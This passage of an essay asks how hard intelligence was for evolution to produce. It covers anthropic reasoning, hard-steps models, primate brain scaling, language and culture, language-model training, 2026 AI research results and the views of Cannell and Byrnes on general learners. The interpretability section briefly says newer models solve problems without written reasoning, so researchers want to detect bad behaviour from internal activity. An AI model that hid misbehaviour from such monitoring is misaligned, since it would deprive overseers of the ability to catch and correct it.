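However, evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often favoured smaller ones. Much of selection acted on the competition between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, using tests of gradually increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors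 of ten), and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of ten orders would bring the lower estimate within reach of today's chips, but the upper estimate would need more than twenty. They also left out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be small if abstract puzzles are enough and impossibly large if they are not.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends on a number that nobody knows. Engineers have meanwhile made progress by other means. According to Epoch AI, training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total. A year at 10³¹ operations per second is about 3 × 10³⁸ operations, roughly 600 billion times as many.

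### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions of the argument assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. We cannot infer this from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth, because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on its own planet. Shulman compares this with the case of sonar, where the inference does work. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find bats and dolphins using it, so finding it is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

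Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if heads or a thousand if tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of them. What should you believe about the coin, before and after you learn that your room number is 10 or lower?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who actually exist. Before you see the number, heads and tails are equally likely, since everyone is in your position either way. A number of 10 or lower is certain after heads but has a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

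Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that your number is 10 or lower brings the odds back to even.

The two approaches disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If we use self-sampling and compare ourselves only with other evolved civilisations, it isn't evidence for or against this, because all of them observe that intelligence evolved. Self-indication strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us. Someone who initially considered easy evolution and the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ case equally likely would end up favouring easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, which no evidence from biology could realistically outweigh.

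Self-indication looks too powerful because it supports a conclusion about biology with hardly any biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Even supporters of self-indication should not conclude that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If it did, it would usually appear early in a planet's history, and civilisations older than ours might have taken over the galaxy before we evolved.

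*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises the physicist Daniel Whitmire's objection to the idea that our existence tells us nothing about how easily life starts. Whitmire says we should judge evidence as if we did not yet know it. Life on Earth would then have seemed more likely if life starts easily, so its existence supports that hypothesis. This would be convincing if someone had picked out the Earth in advance and then checked it for life. But we consider the Earth only because we live here, and with enough planets there would be observers somewhere even if life almost never began.

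### What a second clever lineage adds

Evidence that intelligence evolved more than once avoids part of this problem. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must belong to an intelligent lineage, but they could ask even if crows and octopuses had never become clever.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that clever brains are equally likely to evolve from simple nervous systems easily or only by extraordinary luck. If it happens easily, a planet with one clever lineage has a 90 percent chance of having a second. If it takes extraordinary luck, the chance is 1 percent. Our own cleverness leaves the odds at 1 to 1, because we would observe it in either case. Finding a second clever lineage multiplies the odds in favor of the easy hypothesis by 0.90/0.01, or 90, which raises its probability from 50 to about 99 percent.

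But evolution might have needed its luck at some other stage. The table uses the same made-up figures with four hypotheses instead of two.

| Stage that needed extraordinary luck | Initial probability | Chance of a second clever lineage | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 90% | 33% |
| Before the clever lineages separated | 25% | 90% | 33% |
| From simple nervous systems to clever animals | 25% | 1% | 0.4% |
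| From clever animals to humans | 25% | 90% | 33% |

The second lineage nearly eliminates one hypothesis but does not help distinguish between the other three, so the probability that intelligence needed extraordinary luck falls only from 75 to 67 percent. This is why Shulman and Bostrom say that convergence rules out particular ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but does not show that it was easy.

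Octopuses and humans may both have benefited from luck that came before their lineages separated. Their common ancestor already had neurons, and it may have had some obscure feature that let its descendants evolve large brains, much as the opsins it passed on later let them evolve eyes. Some biologists think that comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, evolved neurons separately. If so, neurons may not have needed much luck to evolve. Intelligent animals would also share any luck in the Earth's geology or climate. A hidden advantage in the design of early neurons would matter a great deal to engineers trying to build intelligence, but luck with the planet would matter less because they already have a habitable one.

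Animals that behave cleverly may have brains that evolution could not easily develop further. Shulman and Bostrom compare these brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess but do not lead to general intelligence. If a crow's brain is like this, we can infer little about how hard it was for our brains to evolve from how easily the crow's did.

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. Humans occupied the niche a second technological species might have filled, and drove many other animals to extinction. If such a species appeared about once every 10 million years, the chance of another appearing during the roughly 100,000 years in which humans spread across the world would be only 1 percent. Neanderthals came closest, but they are not an independent case, since they inherited most of their abilities from an ancestor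 they shared with us.

### Locks, hard steps and the age of the Earth

The timing of human evolution gives further evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, he argued, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a strange coincidence if the usual time were close to the sun's lifetime, because evolution and the burning of stars seem unrelated. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a star's lifetime, so only a few lucky planets produce it in time.

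He supposed that these planets had passed through one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available. *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, illustrates such a history with the example of a person who must open five combination locks in an hour by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, so on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about those who succeed.

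In a typical successful attempt, the two easiest locks take about their usual time and each of the others takes roughly a quarter of an hour. The 100-hour lock takes no longer than the 10-hour lock, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. About a quarter of an hour is also left at the end. We therefore cannot tell from a successful history whether a step was hard or almost impossible, but we can estimate how many hard steps there were.

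If each hard step has a small and constant chance of happening, the probability of completing n of them in order by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed at some point during their habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)⁷ is about 0.22, so roughly a fifth of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as ours did. With 20 steps the share is about 1 percent, and with 100 it is less than one in a billion. The average time left over is T/(n + 1), where T is the total habitable time and n is the number of hard steps, so our remaining 1.1 billion years suggest about four hard steps.

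These results depend on how long the Earth will stay habitable. Carter at first proposed only one or two steps because he expected the Earth to last as long as the sun. He later raised his estimate to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) supports a newer estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for another 1.86 billion years, which points back towards two or three steps.

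Hard steps that fall at random over billions of years are unlikely to fall close together. If there were five and the last has just happened, the chance that any of the other four happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 4 × 6 million/4.5 billion, or 0.5 percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contained at most one hard step.

The bound rules out a long series of unlikely steps in the human lineage but allows a single extremely unlikely one. The model even gives some reason to expect one, because observers should appear soon after the last hard step. Carter listed two candidates for hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

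The model also leaves out a kind of difficulty that matters for brains. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that cannot develop into human-level intelligence, and whichever form comes first might prevent others from evolving. Intelligence would then be very rare, yet planets that got the right form would have the same timeline as if nothing had been difficult.

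### Whether the delay was due to oxygen

Carter could think of no reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it was easy to evolve, but geologists can think of several. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They consider the five candidates that other researchers propose most often: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

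Mills and colleagues point out that an evolutionary step can look unique without having been unlikely, because other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. For example, biologists long thought that a cell had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. They then found an amoeba whose ancestors had done much the same thing within the past 140 million years. Only three species of this kind are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have learned of them. A successful lineage may also prevent others from repeating its step by using up the available resources or changing the environment.

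On one account, humans appeared so late in Earth's history mainly because the atmosphere had too little oxygen. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and open fires need nearly 90 percent. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, so the Earth could not have supported human beings for the first 91 percent of its history.

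Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any particular step might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he says this doesn't explain why the gaps between steps are similar in length to one another and to the time the Earth has left, as they would be if the steps were hard. He also asks why we see no sign of other civilisations if planets like ours regularly produce them.

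The similar gaps between steps give Hanson less support than he suggests. Mills and colleagues put the average gap at 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. In a history of five hard steps, the gaps should have the same average length, but with a standard deviation of about 85 percent of the mean. The actual gaps vary less. This may be chance, since there are so few of them, and researchers also chose the steps knowing when they happened.

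Most of this dispute concerns steps that engineers can skip. Building an intelligent machine doesn't require reinventing photosynthesis or the cell nucleus, so such steps could have been extremely hard for evolution without making intelligence hard to reproduce. The last candidate on the list, the origin of our own species, is harder to set aside.

### From ape to human

Much of what is known about this last step suggests that it enlarged an existing design. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues compared the human brain's 86 billion neurons with the numbers in other primates. In primates, the number of neurons grows in proportion to the size of the brain, and a typical primate with a brain as large as ours would have about 93 billion. In rodents, neurons become larger and sparser as the brain grows, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing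 about 35 kilograms. By this measure humans have a scaled-up primate brain, and its unusually dense packing of neurons goes back to early primates.

The proportions inside the brain fit the same pattern. Herculano-Houzel's group later found that the part of the prefrontal cortex they examined holds about 8 percent of the neurons in the human cortex, about the same share as in other primates. This result is disputed, because other researchers, who measured volumes on brain scans, found that the human prefrontal cortex is larger than expected.

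If a bigger primate brain is all it takes, why did gorillas never evolve one? Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel suggested in 2012 that gorillas could not eat enough to support it. They calculated that an ape with our brain and body size would have to spend more than nine hours a day feeding on raw food, and proposed that cooking removed this limit for our ancestors. The details are uncertain, but we could not infer from such an energy limit how difficult the design is, since an engineer with a reliable electricity supply would not face it.

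The number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. One study of the long-finned pilot whale estimated that its cortex has 37 billion neurons, more than twice as many as the human cortex. Herculano-Houzel doubts such high figures. If they are right, having more cortical neurons is not enough to produce a technological species, though whales also lack hands and cannot light fires.

Geneticists have found many genetic changes specific to humans. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that arose by partial duplication after our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees, makes the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply more. Marmoset brains are normally smooth, but marmoset fetuses given this gene grew a larger cortex with folds. Another duplicated gene, *SRGAP2C*, makes synapses mature more slowly. Mice that carry it form more connections between cortical areas and learn more quickly to tell textures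 apart. About 3,000 short stretches of DNA that hardly vary among other mammals have also changed rapidly in humans, and many of them help to switch genes on or off.

At the level of cells, the differences are modest. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared one area of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. The species shared nearly all their types of neuron, and only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans. But a comparison of ten mammals found that large layer 5 neurons in humans have fewer of certain ion channels than expected for their size, which may save energy.

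These discoveries mostly concern how many neurons grow, how long they take to mature and how densely they connect. None so far looks like a new type of circuit or a new learning rule. That favours the view that evolution adjusted an existing system, and natural selection produces small adjustments most easily. But the experiments test one gene at a time in animals that do not speak or reason as people do, so they could easily miss a change whose benefit depends on several others.

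### Language and accumulated culture

A modest biological change could have had a very large effect if it allowed knowledge to build up from one generation to the next. If each generation discovers one unit of useful knowledge and passes on 90 percent of everything it knows, the total will level off at 10 units. If the share passed on rises to 99 percent, the total will level off at 100 units, even though no individual has become better at discovering things. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes a similar threshold, beyond which each idea is copied to more than one new person on average and so begins to spread like an epidemic.

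History supports a large role for culture in human achievement. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing is even younger. People did not need new brains to invent either. The gap between a chimpanzee's achievements and those of a modern physicist is therefore a poor measure of the difference between their brains.

In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues compared how well young children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys build on discoveries made by others in their group. They gave each group a puzzle box with three stages, each of which required completing the one before. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, and no capuchins did. The children taught and imitated one another and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees and capuchins hardly did.

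Later experiments narrowed the gap between humans and other animals. In 2024 a team reported that none of 66 chimpanzees worked out how to operate a food dispenser in three months, but that 14 learned after the researchers trained one member of each group. Bumblebees can also learn from a trained companion to open a box that they never manage to open on their own. Other animals can therefore learn skills they would not have invented, but they have not built up long chains of such skills.

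Language makes these chains much easier to build, and it may have been hard to evolve. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that only two steps in the history of life were hard in a distinctive way, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the code helps to produce or maintain the interpreter. DNA, for instance, contains the instructions for the molecules that read it. The paper uses game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths can establish a code and its interpreter together.

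This is a conjecture about why language is rare, and it does not give a probability. Language also had more to start from than the genetic code did. Many monkeys give alarm calls that others understand, so some signals and listeners existed long before grammar. Mills and colleagues cite a review that found precursors in other animals for every higher human ability. A precursor may be far from the finished ability, but its existence makes it more plausible that natural selection could produce the ability in small, useful stages.

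Two cases help separate what culture supplies from what the brain supplies. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people using a keyboard of symbols, learned to understand hundreds of simple spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child, but his own messages rarely went beyond two or three symbols. In Nicaragua, deaf children with no shared language came together in new schools from the late 1970s and developed a sign language. Younger pupils gave it a richer grammar than their elders used. Because these children developed a full language with very little to copy, while Kanzi did not acquire one despite rich exposure to human culture, human brains must contribute something important, even though culture supplies much of what people know.

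Engineers can use our language and culture instead of waiting for new ones to develop, but they still need a system that can learn from both as a child does. If our lineage passed through one extremely unlikely step after it split from the chimpanzee lineage, that step may have made such learning possible, and no other lineage has repeated it.

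## What AI systems show about the step from vision to general intelligence

The argument from convergence assumes that what holds for the visual cortex holds for the rest of the cortex. Serre and Poggio (2010) made this assumption explicit in *A Neuromorphic Approach to Computer Vision*, suggesting that the visual cortex might be a "proxy" for the whole cortex, and so for intelligence. They hoped that even a partial account of what the visual cortex computes would lead to explanations of language and planning.

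Their own model covered much less. It passes an image through alternating stages of simple and complex units. Simple units combine features into more complicated ones, and complex units respond to the same feature over a range of positions and sizes. When people and the model had to judge quickly whether a picture contained an animal, both were right about 90 percent of the time on the least cluttered pictures and did worse as clutter increased. Serre and Poggio say that the model describes roughly the first 100 to 200 milliseconds of seeing, because it leaves out the many connections from higher areas back to lower ones. It also only sorts pictures into categories, whereas a person who keeps looking works out what is going on in the scene.

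### Fast recognition and slower kinds of thought

Recognising an object at a glance is unusually easy to train. Each labelled photograph comes with a definite right answer, so a program can measure a network's error at once, and there are millions of such photographs. Planning provides much less feedback. When a year-long project fails, the failure doesn't show which of a thousand decisions was to blame. Small errors also build up, so a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step plan without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Learning over many years is harder still, because new knowledge must not erase the old and nobody provides a list of what to learn next.

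Language seems to have the same difficulty as planning, since there is rarely only one right thing to say. Engineers got around this by training systems to predict the next piece of a text that someone has already written. This task has a right answer at every point, so ordinary writing became as good a source of training examples as labelled photographs.

Vision networks matched people on ImageNet years before any AI system could hold a useful conversation, so solving fast recognition was not enough to produce other abilities. The training method transferred to other tasks much better than the trained networks did. Engineers designed the transformer in 2017 to translate text, and later found that it also worked well on photographs. A network trained only on photographs cannot read a contract, but the same design and learning algorithm can learn from either photographs or text. Studying vision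 may therefore show fairly well how the rest of the cortex learns but reveal little about what it learns.

Even within vision, learned features worked better than designed ones. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the older models from Poggio's group as a fixed arrangement of stages with built-in edge detectors and a little learning. A version that Serre and Poggio discuss recognised about 55 percent of pictures in a collection with 101 categories, which was close to the best at the time. Networks that learned nearly all their features from examples soon overtook it.

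### How engineers train a language model

A working AI system shows that the method used to build it is sufficient for whatever the system can do, although the brain may use a different method. This evidence also avoids the observation selection effect that weakens arguments from our own evolution, because we would still exist even if the engineers had failed to build these systems.

A language model is an artificial network, usually a transformer. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually follows a probability of p, its error is

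L = −log₂ p.

A probability of 1/2 therefore costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight w would change the error, and the training program adjusts all the weights a little:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w.

The small number η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Much of what people know helps with predicting the next token. In a worked sum, for example, a network that can add will predict the token after the equals sign better than one that cannot.

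At this stage the network continues any text plausibly, including text full of mistakes. Engineers next train it on examples of good answers, and then reinforce the answers that succeed. In a simple version of reinforcement, the network writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores each one. If R is the score of an answer, R̄ the average score, and P the probability that the network gave to the whole answer, each weight changes by

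Δw = η (R − R̄) ∂(log P)/∂w.

Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer gets a multiplier of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The network becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to the right answer. Reinforcement can take a model beyond imitation, because an answer can score well even if nobody has written it before.

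Karpathy's 200 lines of code contain the whole first stage. A company's training system is much longer because it must also filter text, coordinate thousands of chips and score many kinds of answer. Suppose this takes 10 million characters of code, or 80 million bits. A network with a trillion eight-bit weights would hold 8 trillion bits, 100,000 times as many. The weights may contain a good deal of repetition, but the code would still be far shorter than what the network learns.

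The recipe is also longer than the equations alone. An answer key is enough to score a mathematical problem, but scoring advice to a patient requires rules about accuracy, caution and tone. These rules resemble the innate goals that Marblestone thinks evolution put into the brain, and a fair count of the recipe's bits has to include them.

### What the systems can do in 2026

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and run programs, on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert on the topic could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring specialties would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. The researchers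 first marked several of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions.

One problem was to adapt a published calculation about a kind of black hole from five dimensions to four. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. An agent had to find or remember the method, change the equations, and write a program that could handle the points where the equations break down. Two of the weaker models just reused the five-dimensional formulas. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. That problem ran in the opposite direction, from a given curve to an equation that would produce it.

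Chandra and colleagues describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend known techniques without requiring great originality. Results in mathematics from the same autumn did require it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports the proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial of degree d has inputs that are all 0 or 1 and an output that lies between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, then at least one input has a substantial influence on the output. The minimum influence depends on d but not on the number of inputs. A startup called Physical Superintelligence found the proof with an unreleased Anthropic model and its own research software. Aaronson does not know how much the software contributed.

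Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that by late November AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to the power 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. Many experts had been confident that the exponent was 2.

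Proving a theorem that experts had failed to prove for decades is very different from sorting photographs, because it takes a long chain of intermediate results. Nobody wrote separate modules for number theory and quantum computing. Some of the most demanding kinds of human thought therefore don't require the thousands of hand-built modules that Ng remembered from the early days of AI.

Like object recognition, though, these successes had a clear target. A program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof, and Chandra's team chose problems with answers that a computer could grade. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Chandra and colleagues write that when a physics problem proves too hard, a good researcher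 finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current agents are not good at this, and when asked to propose new problems, they dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra's team could not measure these impressions and do not claim that the weakness will last.

### What the training text contributes

Unlike evolution, language models start from training text that contains the concepts, methods and mistakes of thousands of years of human thought. On the physics test, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web search, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Many of the problems depend on formulas that a human would have to look up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the research literature.

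AI systems' dependence on human writing matters mainly for conclusions about the brain, since engineers can simply use the writing. A short training recipe applied to a large body of human writing produces a system that can do mathematics. The systems built so far don't show whether the same recipe could have produced that body of writing from scratch.

Models also need far more text than people do. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by the age of ten, about 150,000 times fewer. Companies now seldom publish how much text they use to train their best models. Entrants in the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, train models on 100 million words or fewer, and the best have learned much of English grammar. Models trained on this little text can therefore learn some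 of what a child learns, but none can do research-level physics.

Children also learn from their other senses. If the optic nerve carries 10 million bits per second, the lower of the two estimates, a child awake for 12 hours a day receives about 1.6 quadrillion bits through each eye in ten years. Llama 3's training text, at about 17 bits per token, comes to a sixth of that. But most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and children born blind learn to speak and reason, so sight cannot account for most of the gap.

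Inherited knowledge might partly explain why people need fewer examples than AI systems do. In 2015 a reader of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* objected that deep learning needed a collection as large as ImageNet to recognise objects, while people learn from much less evidence and must therefore start with stronger assumptions about the world. Serre and Poggio suggest instead that earlier experience lets a child, or even a monkey, learn to recognise something new from a handful of examples, which would explain part of the gap. Once the visual system has learned to ignore differences in position and size, two faces may be enough to learn the difference between two people.

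Trained language models do something similar when they learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt. The large gap between people and models is therefore in learning from scratch, and it may be much smaller for each task learned later. Either explanation is compatible with a short genome, because an assumption such as "objects stay the same when they move" takes few bits to state.

### Explaining what a model has learned

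*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers' attempts to explain how trained networks reach their answers. They first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, and found few. In 2023 they had more success looking for combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Since 10,000 neurons form nearly 50 million pairs, a network that uses this scheme can represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

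By 2025 this approach had also run into problems. Different teams mapped the same model differently, and a combination that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious passage, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

Two leading research groups have since changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that a team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim at fully understanding the mechanisms of its networks and now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it urgent to detect bad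 behaviour from their internal activity. The change therefore partly reflects priorities, and is only weak evidence that a full explanation is out of reach.

Some evidence also suggests that neural networks are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this an important result but warns against comparing it directly with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent. A list of neurons' jobs would not explain why a network produced a particular output, just as a list of employees' jobs would not explain why a large company made a particular decision.

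The outputs of these systems vary just as much in how easy they are to understand. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) presents that proof in four main steps and connects each to existing mathematics. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, has been much more difficult to follow. It was among 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. She called one of the paper's constructions "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

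### Cannell and the case for scale

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) is one of the clearest early statements of the view that a simple learner is enough. Cannell contrasts this view with evolved modularity, the theory of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of inborn programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. In his account, a mind needs to start with only some assumptions about the world, some goals and a learning algorithm, and it learns nearly everything else from experience.

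Cannell estimates that 99.999 percent of the information in an adult mind comes from culture, which is hard to reconcile with Zheng and Meister's figures. If the brain's inherited instructions take up Kurzweil's 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, a person would have to learn 20 trillion bits to reach that percentage. At Zheng and Meister's rate, a person could learn only about 30 billion bits in a lifetime. Most of the information would still be learned, but the share would be 99.3 percent. Cannell could reply that people absorb far more than this rate suggests.

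Cannell predicted that general AI would arrive around when artificial networks had computing power similar to the brain's, and that new architectures would matter less than computing power and learned content. The first prediction is difficult to check because estimates of the brain's computation vary so much. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 3 × 10²³ in ten years. Cannell has since used a figure of about 10²⁵ operations for training a human brain. Grok 4's training took more than 1,500 times the lower figure and 50 times the higher one. The second prediction has held up well, since today's systems rely mainly on a general learning algorithm and large amounts of data and computation.

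Cannell also expected AI to think much as people do, because it would learn from the same data. Moshkovitz's reaction is weak evidence against this, though bad writing can also make a paper's ordinary ideas seem alien.

### Byrnes and the missing core

Byrnes agrees with Cannell that the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and he considers it the main source of human intelligence. But in 2025 he argued that language models lack this "simple(ish) core". He thinks nearly all their power comes from imitating human text, and that engineers make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computation and labour. People invented farming, science and rockets with a single brain design and nobody to imitate. The deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammar, and Byrnes does not expect a language model to do that without any language in its training data.

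He therefore predicts that language models will never carry out the most ambitious human projects unaided, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. He expects someone to discover a different algorithm, closer to the brain's, that could reach human level with roughly one gaming graphics card, even for training. Researchers might then need 30 person-years or less to get from its first impressive results to far beyond human ability. He compares this to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a system to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it well past that level.

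Byrnes answered the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful algorithm by arguing that important ideas can be simple in hindsight and still take a very long time to find. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. The AI proof of the hypothesis doesn't weaken that answer, but it counts against another part of his argument. He thought that imitation naturally limited language models to existing human knowledge and that they would remain research aids comparable to a search engine, but in mathematics they have gone well beyond both.

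Byrnes had considered reinforcement learning with checkable answers and did not expect it to make language models superhuman in every field. The mathematical results do not settle whether he is right, because no program can check a business plan the way Lean checks a proof. The difference in how much text children and models need also fits his view that the brain has a better algorithm, but it could come from inherited assumptions instead. Until someone builds the algorithm, nobody can test his estimate of how little computation it needs.

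Byrnes's critics also question the comparison with people. A human brain needs years of contact with adults before it can do anything remarkable, and no great inventor grew up without it. Imitation may therefore be a larger part of human intelligence than he allows. The critics add that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, and they infer that data and scale matter more than a missing algorithm. But the designs might all share the same flaw. There is also a modest counterexample on the creation of language. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simulated agents together without giving them any human language, and the agents developed strings of symbols with consistent meanings, though nothing close to a human grammar.

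### Those who expect many mechanisms

If intelligence requires many separate mechanisms, as Minsky thought and as Marcus and his colleagues proposed for the cortex, a general learner should keep running into obstacles that each require engineers to build something new. Terrence Sejnowski, who worked on edge filters with Bell, has listed seven major improvements of this kind, inspired by brain systems, that language models would need to become autonomous.

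The results of 2026 are a serious problem for the strong form of this view, at least for language, mathematics and programming. A weaker form is still plausible. A network may develop specialised mechanisms during training, in which case the finished system is as varied as Minsky's society even though its designers specified none of the variety. The systems that do research are also more than networks, because engineers give them tools to search, run programs, keep notes and check proofs. In the physics test, web search made little difference to the best models, but the researchers never tested them without the ability to run programs, so the test cannot show how much that ability contributed.

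Training a network only on what a ten-year-old has seen, heard and done, and then testing it on open-ended tasks, could separate the three views. If Cannell is right, a large enough general learner with suitable initial goals should do well. Byrnes would expect a language model to fail and an algorithm like the cortex's to succeed. If intelligence needs many mechanisms, both should fail until engineers add the structure the child was born with.
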